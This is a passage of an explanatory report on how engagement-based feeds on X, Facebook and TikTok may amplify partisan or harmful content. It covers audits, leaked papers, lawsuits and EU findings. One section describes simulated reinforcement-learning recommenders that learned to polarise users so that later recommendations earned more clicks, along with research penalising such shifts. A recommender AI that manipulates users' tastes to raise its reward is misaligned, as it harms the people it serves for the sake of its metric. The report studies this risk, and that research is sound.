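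|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Far right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

With the personalised ranking, left-wing and right-wing users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly. The articles people clicked became significantly more extreme on every topic except climate change, and the gap between the two sides grew on every topic except gender policies.

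The experiment shows that a feedback loop can form with real people, but it changed personalisation and the weight on sharing at the same time, so it cannot show which mattered. Each topic had only three separate lists per condition. The significance tests treated every click as independent, although each click helped order the list for later participants, so the results are less certain than the number of participants suggests. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured only clicks and shares, and a few minutes of reading may not change anyone's opinion.

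### When a system gains by changing tastes

In the feedback models, people's tastes stay the same and only the ranked list changes. If behaviour also shapes tastes, as Franklin and colleagues argue, a system that maximises engagement over a long period can increase it by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

A small preference-dynamics model, which describes how tastes change over time, illustrates this with invented numbers. A system shows a user one post a day. At first the user clicks on general news 50% of the time and on partisan posts 30% of the time. Each partisan post has a 20% chance of giving the user a lasting partisan taste, after which they click on partisan posts 80% of the time. The table compares the expected clicks from two fixed strategies.

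| Days counted | General news every day | Partisan posts every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.5 |

A system that maximises clicks over one day shows general news. One that maximises clicks over a week or more shows partisan posts, which get fewer clicks at first but more later, because they make the user more predictable. If the system does this to people on both sides, it drives them apart. It needs only a record of which sequences of posts led to more clicks, and no concept of politics.

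Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, can find such strategies. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2023) simulated a recommender of political content. The recommender learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched their new views more likely to succeed.

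*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests a way to prevent this. The researchers trained a model on simulated users' past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They compared that change with a "safe" one, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's interference. When they penalised recommenders for departing from the safe path, the recommenders avoided manipulating the simulated users and still produced engagement.

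These simulations show that the strategy is possible, not that deployed systems use it. The programmers decided that simulated users could become partisan and that partisans would be easier to please. If people who love cooking were the most reliable clickers, the same algorithm would push users' tastes toward cooking. Real tastes may also be much harder to change than simulated ones that can move 20% a day.

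The ranking score in X's published code depends on how a person is likely to respond to each post now, so it takes little account of how a post might change that person's responses next month. A company could still end up with a feed that changes people's tastes by choosing between versions of it. In the example, a two-week test would favour the partisan version by 8.8 clicks to 7, and the company might launch it without knowing why it got more clicks.

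### A platform with a political target

*Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) studies a platform that wants to raise or lower political participation. The platform can only choose who sees which posts. It cannot write or edit posts, or tell anyone what to do.

Each user leans left or right and writes one post, which usually matches that leaning. The user then decides how strongly to take part in, say, a right-wing campaign. The best level for them depends on the public mood, which the model defines as the sum of everyone's posts, and on their own leaning. They also dislike acting differently from other people. Each user therefore tries to minimise

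(1 − α) × (action − ideal action)² + α × (average squared distance from other people's actions)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to conform.

A post gives its readers information about the public mood and also about its author, whose behaviour they want to match. Users see how many others have read it, and a larger audience makes them respond more strongly, because they expect the other readers to respond too. The weight they give to the post itself, rather than to what they would have expected without seeing it, is

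weight = (1 − α)(n − 1) / (n − 1 − αr)

where n is the number of users and r is the number of people other than the author who see the post. With four users and α = 0.4, the weight is 60% if only the author sees the post, 69% with one reader, 82% with two and 100% with three.

The platform maximises participation by showing every right-wing post to everyone and hiding every left-wing post. It minimises participation by doing the reverse. Suppose two of the four users lean each way, 80% of posts match their author's leaning, and users care equally about the public mood and their own leaning. Chitiva and Hernández's formula then gives an expected total participation of 10 if everyone sees every post. The platform can raise this to 12.2 or lower it to 7.8 by choosing which posts to show.

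Total participation depends on how many people read each post, not on who they are. In this example, the 4,096 ways to decide who sees whom produce only 55 different expected totals. The platform can therefore reach the same political result with feeds that affect users very differently. In another four-user example, Chitiva and Hernández gave one left-wing user's post an extra reader. Total participation fell by the same amount whoever the reader was. The spread of people's actions rose by 13.7% if the reader leaned left, and fell by 3.7% or 6.7%, depending on the user, if the reader leaned right. A regulator could therefore ask for the less divisive option without hindering the platform's aim.

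In Chitiva and Hernández's model, polarisation is not always greatest when people see only their own side. They define polarisation as the variance of everyone's actions, which includes disagreement within each side. In one example, three left-wing and three right-wing users strongly wish to conform and care much more about the public mood than about their own leaning.

| Who people see | Average squared gap, same side | Average squared gap, opposite sides | Variance of all actions |
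|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own side | 0.000001 | 1.7148 | 0.4287 |
| Only the other side | 0.4982 | 1.7112 | 0.5108 |

People who see only their own side's posts all read the same things and act almost identically to their allies. If they see only the other side's posts instead, their allies don't see what they write, so each person knows something the others on their side don't. Allies then end up disagreeing with each other, while the gap between the two sides barely changes.

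The surprising result therefore depends partly on how polarisation is defined. If ideological polarisation means the distance between the two sides, as it usually does, the segregated feed is still the most polarising in this example, by a small margin. When users care mostly about their own leaning, the segregated feed is the most polarising on both measures. Even so, evidence that people read only their own side does not show how far apart their views are.

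Users in the model don't realise that the platform selects their feed to influence them. They treat the posts they see as a fair sample and assume that the ones they don't see are average. The results would not hold if users knew the selection rule. People who distrust a platform may discount what it shows them, which would narrow the range it can reach. Posts in the model are also automatic, whereas real campaigns write posts to attract an audience. Chitiva and Hernández point to a field experiment in which X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, but that effect does not show what the owner wanted.

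### Telling the mechanisms apart

| | Popularity feedback | Preference change | Political target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's tastes or leanings | Fixed | Change with what they see | Fixed |
| Main assumption about people | Extreme users like and share more | A feed can give people tastes that are easier to satisfy | Users want to act like others and don't notice the selection |
| What the platform maximises | Engagement now | Engagement over a long period | Closeness to a political target |

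More than one of these mechanisms could operate on the same platform, and each could produce a feed full of partisan posts. To tell which are at work, researchers would need to look at what happens when the feed changes and what the partisan posts cost the platform.

If popularity feedback is pushing moderate posts down the list, cutting the weight on likes and shares for everyone should bring them back up, even if nobody's tastes have changed. The effect should be strong for political news and weak or reversed for topics where extreme users don't share more. A company could test this by changing the ranking throughout some countries and leaving it unchanged in others, since changing it for only a small sample of users would miss most of the feedback.

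To detect a change in tastes, researchers could randomly assign people to different feeds for several months and then offer everyone the same balanced list of articles. If the feeds had changed people's tastes, the groups would choose different articles. Their behaviour on their ordinary feeds would be less informative, because they may still follow accounts the algorithm introduced to them. A difference between the groups would show that the feed changes tastes, but not that the system had learned to change them on purpose.

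Engagement records could help show whether a platform ranks posts for profit or for political ends. A platform that only maximises immediate engagement would not choose a post over one it expects to be more engaging. A system designed to change people's tastes would make such choices early on and recover the lost engagement later. An owner with a political goal might accept the loss permanently. Posts from the favoured side would then reach more people than equally engaging posts from the other side. But if the favoured side's posts also happened to be more engaging, promoting them would not reduce engagement, and researchers would need the ranking code or the company's internal documents to tell the two motives apart.

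## What company code, internal papers and court records show

A platform company's memos and hand-written rules can show what people there wanted, and its internal experiments can show what a change did to users. Code is best for showing how a system turns predictions into a feed. X has published mostly code, while Facebook's leaked papers contain evidence of motives and test results. Lawsuits and regulators have brought out more documents, mostly about young people's health rather than politics.

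### X's code, 2023 to 2026

X first published ranking code in March 2023. In January 2026 it put a rewritten system in a separate public repository.

| Release | What X published | Engagement weights |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 2023 | Twitter's ranking code, including boosts for paying accounts | Listed in a companion file |
| September 2025 | A rebuilt For You feed that can use labels from Grok, X's AI model | All set to zero |
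| January 2026 | A new ranking system adapted from Grok | Withheld |
| May 2026 | An update to that system | Withheld |
| August 2026 | A further update | Published |

The clearest sign of intent is that in 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. If the model gave a paying author's post a score of 0.10 and a free account's post 0.39, someone who followed both would see the paying author's post first, because the boost would raise its score to 0.40. Bekavac and Mayer found that paying authors could also reach non-followers without the usual condition that someone in the reader's network had liked the post or followed the author. They also found that, from July 2023, the code multiplied the scores of creators eligible to sell subscriptions by 1.1 for followers and 1.3 for others.

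Someone had to choose the values of these multipliers, so they show that the company meant to give certain accounts more reach, but not how many extra views those accounts received. None of these boosts runs in the 2025 release. The ranking model in that release does use the checkmark, and payment can also matter in push notifications, because the service that sends them still calls an older program that lists paying authors first by default.

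Some leftover 2023 code also refers to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. That suggests a commercial motive, but the 2025 For You feed never runs this code.

### Where the trail leaves the code

Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 release by starting from the finished For You feed and tracing each decision back through a repository of about 615,000 lines. They set aside any code that the feed could not reach. Because the repository contains both old and new code, 36 references to missing 2023 settings would otherwise have looked like gaps in the current system.

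They found 13 real gaps, where working code depends on something X did not publish. Some of the missing pieces are models, such as the one that predicts engagement. Others are lists that X keeps elsewhere, such as a table of "evergreen" posts that can qualify for extra ways into people's feeds. The release doesn't show who or what puts a post on that list.

The most important gap in X's released code is the real ranking weights. The code contains 30 weights, all of which default to zero. Those values would give every post the same score, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. For 22 of the 30, the code accepts any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so readers can't tell even whether X rewards or penalises an action. The release confirms that X scores posts with a weighted sum of predictions, but without the real weights it doesn't show what the company wanted the ranking to achieve.

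The most politically sensitive discovery was that X can switch on a feature in which Grok labels each post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, as well as noting whether it is spam or violent. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release that uses it. But the code can count how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives and log the totals with the user's ID, although this logging is off by default.

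A company would need such counts whether it wanted to check its feed for political bias or introduce bias. The label is therefore evidence of a mechanism for measuring political exposure, but not of X's intention. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had switched the logging on, or whether unpublished systems used the results for advertising or to train other models. They also could not examine how Grok classifies a post as left-leaning, because X published neither its instructions to Grok nor a definition of the label.

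All these findings describe the published code. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in March 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository had received only two substantive updates by the time of the audit.

### What the Grok-based system still hides

The January 2026 system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict engagement. X adapted the transformer from its Grok-1 model. In its documentation, X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", meaning most of the rules people had written by hand. According to PPC Land, the January model predicted 15 actions for each post, compared with about sixty in the August release.

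The model scores each candidate post independently of the others in the batch. This keeps scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. It also means the model can't lower a post's score because ten other candidates are about the same quarrel. A later step spreads out posts by the same author, but not angry posts by different authors about the same thing.

Replacing rules with a trained model also changes what outsiders can learn from code. They can read a line that multiplies a score by four, but a learned preference for the same authors would be spread across the model's parameters. X left those parameters out of the January release, along with the training data, the weights and the development history. Musk had promised to release the code that selects advertisements, but the repository contained no documentation of it. X called the published code representative of its internal model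 apart from "specific scaling optimizations".

The May update still left outsiders without the weights, which X did not release until August.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook has never published its ranking code in this way. Most of what outsiders know about its 2018 ranking change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and gave to regulators, Congress and journalists in 2021.

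Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 as a way to bring people closer to friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The internal papers show a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff were worried because comments, likes and shares had fallen during 2017. Facebook could have had both motives, since a company can believe that conversation is good for people and also need more of it.

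Facebook measured its new goal, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, with a points system.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a share without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment or message, or a share with added text | 30 |

The company then adjusted the points by whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A substantial comment was worth 30 likes, close to the 27 likes a reply was worth under Twitter's 2023 weights.

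In an invented example, a holiday photo gets 100 likes and 2 substantial comments, and an attack on a politician gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 8 substantial comments. The photo earns 100 + 60 = 160 points, and the attack earns 20 + 100 + 240 = 360. As with X's weights, a kind comment counts the same as a furious one under this formula.

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the fivefold weight on reactions began in 2017. It also reports that an employee asked whether the weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and a colleague answered that it might. The exchange shows that at least some staff were aware of the risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted people to be angry.

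In later papers, Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they found that posts which drew many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. These correlations show that the points system rewarded such posts, but they don't show that it caused people to write them.

The evidence about political parties bears more directly on behaviour. European parties told Facebook researchers that positive posts and posts about policy now reached fewer people, and that attacks on opponents did better. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. An experiment on a few thousand readers would miss this kind of change in what parties post. But the figure is the team's estimate of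 its own conduct, the team had a reason to blame Facebook, and political competition in Poland was also changing for other reasons.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Staff proposed several remedies, and the company's decisions reveal more about its priorities than the original announcement does.

| Proposed change | Decision | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| For political and health posts, stop boosting those likely to spread through long chains of shares | Adopted in spring 2020 | Early tests reduced the spread of false content |
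| Extend that change to other subjects | Refused in 2020 | Zuckerberg did not want it if it materially reduced MSI |
| Reduce the weight of the angry reaction | Cut to 4 likes in 2018 and to zero in September 2020 | Its link with misinformation and other low-quality posts |
| Give predicted comments and shares less influence over political posts | Facebook announced wider tests in August 2021 | Feedback from users about which posts they valued |

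The refusal is the strongest evidence in these papers of a conflict between engagement and reducing harm. The company had a remedy that worked in early tests, but its chief executive made further use of it conditional on its effect on the engagement measure. Hagey and Horwitz take this from a written account of a meeting with Zuckerberg by a staff member who wanted a different decision.

When Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active. Merrill and Oremus report this as an internal test result, so it is evidence that the change affected what users saw. The heavy weight on anger had apparently earned the company nothing. It therefore seems more like a mistake in the user model, which counted an angry click as a sign of interest, than a deliberate trade of public harm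 for profit.

Removing the angry reaction would not have fixed the points system by itself. In the example above, the attack on the politician would lose 100 points but still outscore the photo by 260 to 160, because most of its points came from comments.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan division in some countries had been growing for decades before the company existed. It also said any ranking system can reward some objectionable content, and that it had teams to find and reduce such problems. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, accused the Wall Street Journal of misrepresenting the company's motives.

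The reply about long-term division is partly fair. The internal papers show what Facebook's staff found in posts and heard from political parties, but they don't measure how much the change polarised a country. The survey comparison by Germano and colleagues looked for such an effect from outside the company, but even it provides only weak evidence.

Haugen chose which papers to copy, and reporters chose which to quote. Staff whose job was to find harm wrote many of the papers, so the collection probably contains more warnings than reassurance. Many memos summarise experiments without the data an outsider would need to check them. These weaknesses matter less for a number that a single document can establish, such as the 30 points for a comment, than for a claim about what the company as a whole believed.

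### What US lawsuits have produced

In court, the other side can challenge a document and question the person who wrote it. The recent American cases concern addictive design and young people's mental health. They focus on design partly because of the law. Bekavac and Mayer explain that a US statute protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what users post, but does not protect the platforms' own design decisions. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the statute covers algorithmic recommendations.

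The cases have reached different stages, and only one of the American cases below has produced a jury verdict.

| Case | Outcome by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million verdict in March | Both companies have appealed |
| 47 states against Meta | $17 billion settlement in August | Settled during trial |
| Teenager against Meta | Settlement in October | Settled during trial |
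| European Commission and TikTok, addictive design | Findings in February | Preliminary |
| European Commission and Meta, addictive design | Findings in July | Preliminary |
| European Commission and TikTok, For You feed | Findings in November | Preliminary |
| European Commission and X, checkmarks, advertising records and research data | €120 million fine in December 2025 | X has challenged it in court |

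The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the verdict a day after another jury decided a case in New Mexico. In June, the trial judge refused the companies' request to throw out the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta then appealed and that it disputes the finding that it built its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. YouTube joined the appeal a few days later.

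The jury decided both how the companies had designed their products and whether those products had harmed the woman, so the verdict covers intention and effect. But it concerns one person, and American civil juries only have to find a claim more likely true than not. It also doesn't separate the effects of ranking from those of autoplay, notifications and everything else about the apps.

The states' case might have tested more evidence in public, but a $17 billion settlement ended it before Zuckerberg was due to testify to the jury, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement also requires stronger child-safety measures. The amount is a poor measure of the harm Meta caused, because a company may settle if it expects to lose or if a long trial would cost more money and do more damage to its reputation. In October Meta settled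 with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for damage to her mental health, again during the trial.

Documents from such cases can show more about engagement goals than the outcomes do. In 2024, badly redacted papers in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok exposed the company's tests of a tool meant to limit screen time. NPR reported that average daily use among teenagers fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4%. TikTok kept the tool anyway, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. The company measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in TikTok. The manager's remark is evidence of intention, whereas the test result shows only that the tool had a very small effect. TikTok answered that the state had picked misleading quotations and taken old documents out of context.

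In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The filing described a 2020 internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said its method was flawed. Even with a sound method, the study could not have separated the effect of ranking from the effect of the rest of Facebook.

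*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about design changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users, as companies commonly do to measure a change's effect. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review shows that TikTok recognised repeated exposure as a problem and had built changes to reduce it, but it cannot establish why the boy died.

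Lawyers select documents to win cases, just as leakers select them to make a point. Plaintiffs search a company's files for the most damaging sentence, while the company stresses the passages that help it. A case can settle after newspapers have published one side's selection but before a court has weighed both.

### What European regulators have found

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) identifies these duties as the basis of the latest case against TikTok. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can therefore find a breach because a company studied a risk badly or used weak safeguards. It doesn't have to prove that a product injured a particular person, as the Los Angeles plaintiff had to.

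X received the first fine under the act in December 2025. The Commission found X's paid checkmark deceptive because it looked like proof of identity, and also faulted X's advertising records and its handling of researchers' requests for data. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts, although poor access to data makes ranking harder to study. The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the 2025 decision and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X.

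The addictive-design cases deal more directly with the goals behind a feed. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos puts people on "autopilot". This resembles the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and risk reports as well as published research. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

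The July findings on Instagram and Facebook are similar. The Commission concluded that Meta ignored information about night-time use and how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the decision easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Meta can inspect the Commission's files and reply before any final decision.

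In November the Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. Officials told Martin and other journalists that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The more someone interacts with one kind of video on TikTok, the more of it the For You feed shows them. The Commission is concerned that long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm vulnerable people through repetition, even though each video may be harmless. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules so that the case would be about the feed's behaviour, not about removing content.

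European Commission investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. They concluded that TikTok had identified some of the risks itself but had not analysed them properly. They also concluded that its methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the team had not needed the exact algorithm. If the tests are sound, they are evidence of a mechanism that no published code has shown for TikTok. Outsiders cannot easily judge the tests, because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

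The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want (stated preferences) rather than on signals such as how long they watch (revealed preferences). The KIDS Act, a proposed EU law for children, applies the same idea more cautiously. It would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to minors. A platform might comply with that wording by adding a survey response to its formula with a very small weight.

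## What feeds amplify compared with what users say they want

The European Commission wants TikTok to rank videos by users' stated preferences. This makes sense only if users would ask for different videos from the ones they get when the feed is ranked by their behaviour. Researchers have tested whether this difference exists on X by auditing live feeds without the company's help.

### How an audit works

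In a typical audit, volunteers install a browser extension that copies the posts their algorithmic feed shows them. The researchers also collect a baseline for each volunteer, usually the chronological feed, to account for whom that person follows. Raters score both sets of posts on qualities such as anger, and the researchers compare the average scores.

In an audit, researchers can also ask users how a post makes them feel straight after reading it, but the answers can't show whether the feeling lasts or changes anyone's politics. An audit also doesn't measure how ranking changes what people write. If people have learned to write angrier posts because those spread, the chronological baseline will contain angrier posts too, and the audit will understate the effect of ranking. It will also understate the effect if people follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them.

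### Angrier tweets, and political tweets people didn't want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. It collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, leaving out advertisements. Participants read the roughly 20 tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan and hostile the tweet was, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

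| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
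| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm led readers to report more of every emotion in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds keep people coming back.

The last two rows partly support both critics and defenders of engagement-based ranking. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they wanted the political tweets it picked less than those they would have seen without it. Neither difference is large. Answers ran from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". If their standard deviation were 0.8 (an invented figure), the political result would be like 14 in every 100 answers moving from "indifferent" to "no", and the overall result like 5 in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes".

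The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The political skew probably doesn't explain the results on hostility, because those results held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. But all the participants had agreed to install an extension that read their feed, and they had to judge every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. The question about the other side also measured a reaction to a single tweet rather than a lasting change on a feeling thermometer.

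### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a different feed. Each tweet got 1 point if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see them. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed. They expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the tweets in Twitter's own feed, and were less partisan and less hostile.

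Ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose Twitter shows a left-wing reader two attacks on the left and two on the right, and the reader rejects only the attacks on the left. The number of attacks halves, but both remaining attacks target the right. Partisanship also fell because the new feed had fewer tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore push people towards an echo chamber, where they mostly see views they already hold. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading Twitter's feed.

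The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A real platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side. The scoring also produced many ties. Breaking them in favour of less hostile tweets, rather than at random, made the feed much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. The echo chamber may therefore be avoidable, but only if the ranking also serves a second goal that users didn't ask for.

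Whether people want, on reflection, to see more of their own group may also depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement-based ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may regret favouring their own race on impulse but still endorse favouring their own party.

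### Users' values and the posts X promotes

A person's opinions of 20 tweets are a poor measure of what matters to them in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feed with people's broader values. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They described both people and posts using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring. Participants stated their own values, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed each one.

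The researchers took the posts from accounts each person followed and estimated how each value expressed in a post affected its chance of reaching the For You feed. A positive coefficient means the algorithm amplified that value, and a negative one means the algorithm demoted it.

| Group of values | Examples | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, obeying rules, security | +0.133 |
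| Openness to change | Independence, novelty | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, wealth, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, tolerance | −0.054 |

They then measured how well this pattern matched each person's own priorities, using Spearman's rank correlation. It compares two orderings of the same n items:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

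The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if someone ranks the four groups above in the order self-transcendence, openness, conservation, self-enhancement, the correlation with the algorithm's order is −0.4. If someone ranks them in the order conservation, self-transcendence, openness, self-enhancement, the correlation is +0.4.

Across the 19 values, people's priorities had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and the parties did not differ. The average correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their priorities, but the ranking favoured posts that matched them less.

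| Users' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the algorithm amplified, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users thought it amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

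The mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties both appeared again in the replication, though the correlation for Democrats is modest. The mismatch for Republicans was close to zero in the main study and changed sign in the replication, so the evidence that X's algorithm works against everyone's values is weaker than the evidence that it works against Democrats' values.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that X serves more ragebait to Democrats. The study it covered measured how well posts matched users' values, not how enraging the posts were. A gap between the parties can appear even when the ranking favours the same values for everyone, as it does for the two people in the illustration.

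### Can a language model judge values?

These results depend on the model that rated the posts. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,079 people's ratings of 5,211 posts from X. The raters often disagreed. For example, they all saw concern for others in a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, but they split over whether it expressed humility.

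| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
| One person with another person | 0.201 |
| One person with GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| One person with the trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The adjustment uses each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. All four figures look low partly because the measure is strict. If two raters each mark a different value as faintly present in a post, they agree on the other 17 values, but their ratings have a correlation of about −0.05.

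The final model predicts a person's ratings better than another person's ratings do. Random errors in its ratings would usually weaken a correlation without reversing it, but a consistent bias could turn a positive correlation negative. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were also more likely to see it in a post, so ratings tailored to each user could exaggerate how well the accounts people follow suit them. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues had both readers and GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results, which is reassuring for simpler judgements such as anger.

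### How a reply becomes a request for more

In the study, people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement Epstein and colleagues recorded, but the ranking can give them a much larger share of a post's score. Suppose the system's predictions match that 6.8% share, and reposts count the same as likes. If a reply is worth 27 likes, as in the 2023 weights, replies would supply about 66% of the points from these actions. If a reply is worth 10 likes, as in August 2026, they would still supply 42%.

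A crude user model can treat an angry reply as a sign of interest. If a Democrat replies angrily to a post demanding harsher punishments, the system shows them more such posts, some of which provoke another reply. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this loop affects Democrats more than Republicans because posts expressing Republican values attract most of the engagement on X, which gives Democrats more to argue with.

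The loop fits the data, but the study doesn't establish that it caused the mismatch. The data on personal engagement that included value ratings covered 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, that would be only about 65 replies. The mismatch could also have another cause. Posts that drew a lot of engagement across the whole platform were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats', so an algorithm that favours generally popular posts could show Democrats posts that clash with their values even if they never replied to one. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

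Both audits also predate the ranking system that X published in January 2026. They describe what an engagement-based feed did in 2023 and 2024, and the current feed may not have the same slant.

### Letting users set the values

A language model that can rate posts for values can also help users change what they see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2025 that re-ranked people's own For You feeds. The model scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, and each value had a weight between −1 and 1. A post's rank depended on the weighted sum of its scores. If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 6 on wealth gets 4 − 3 = 1 point, and a post that scores 4 on caring and 0 on wealth gets 4.

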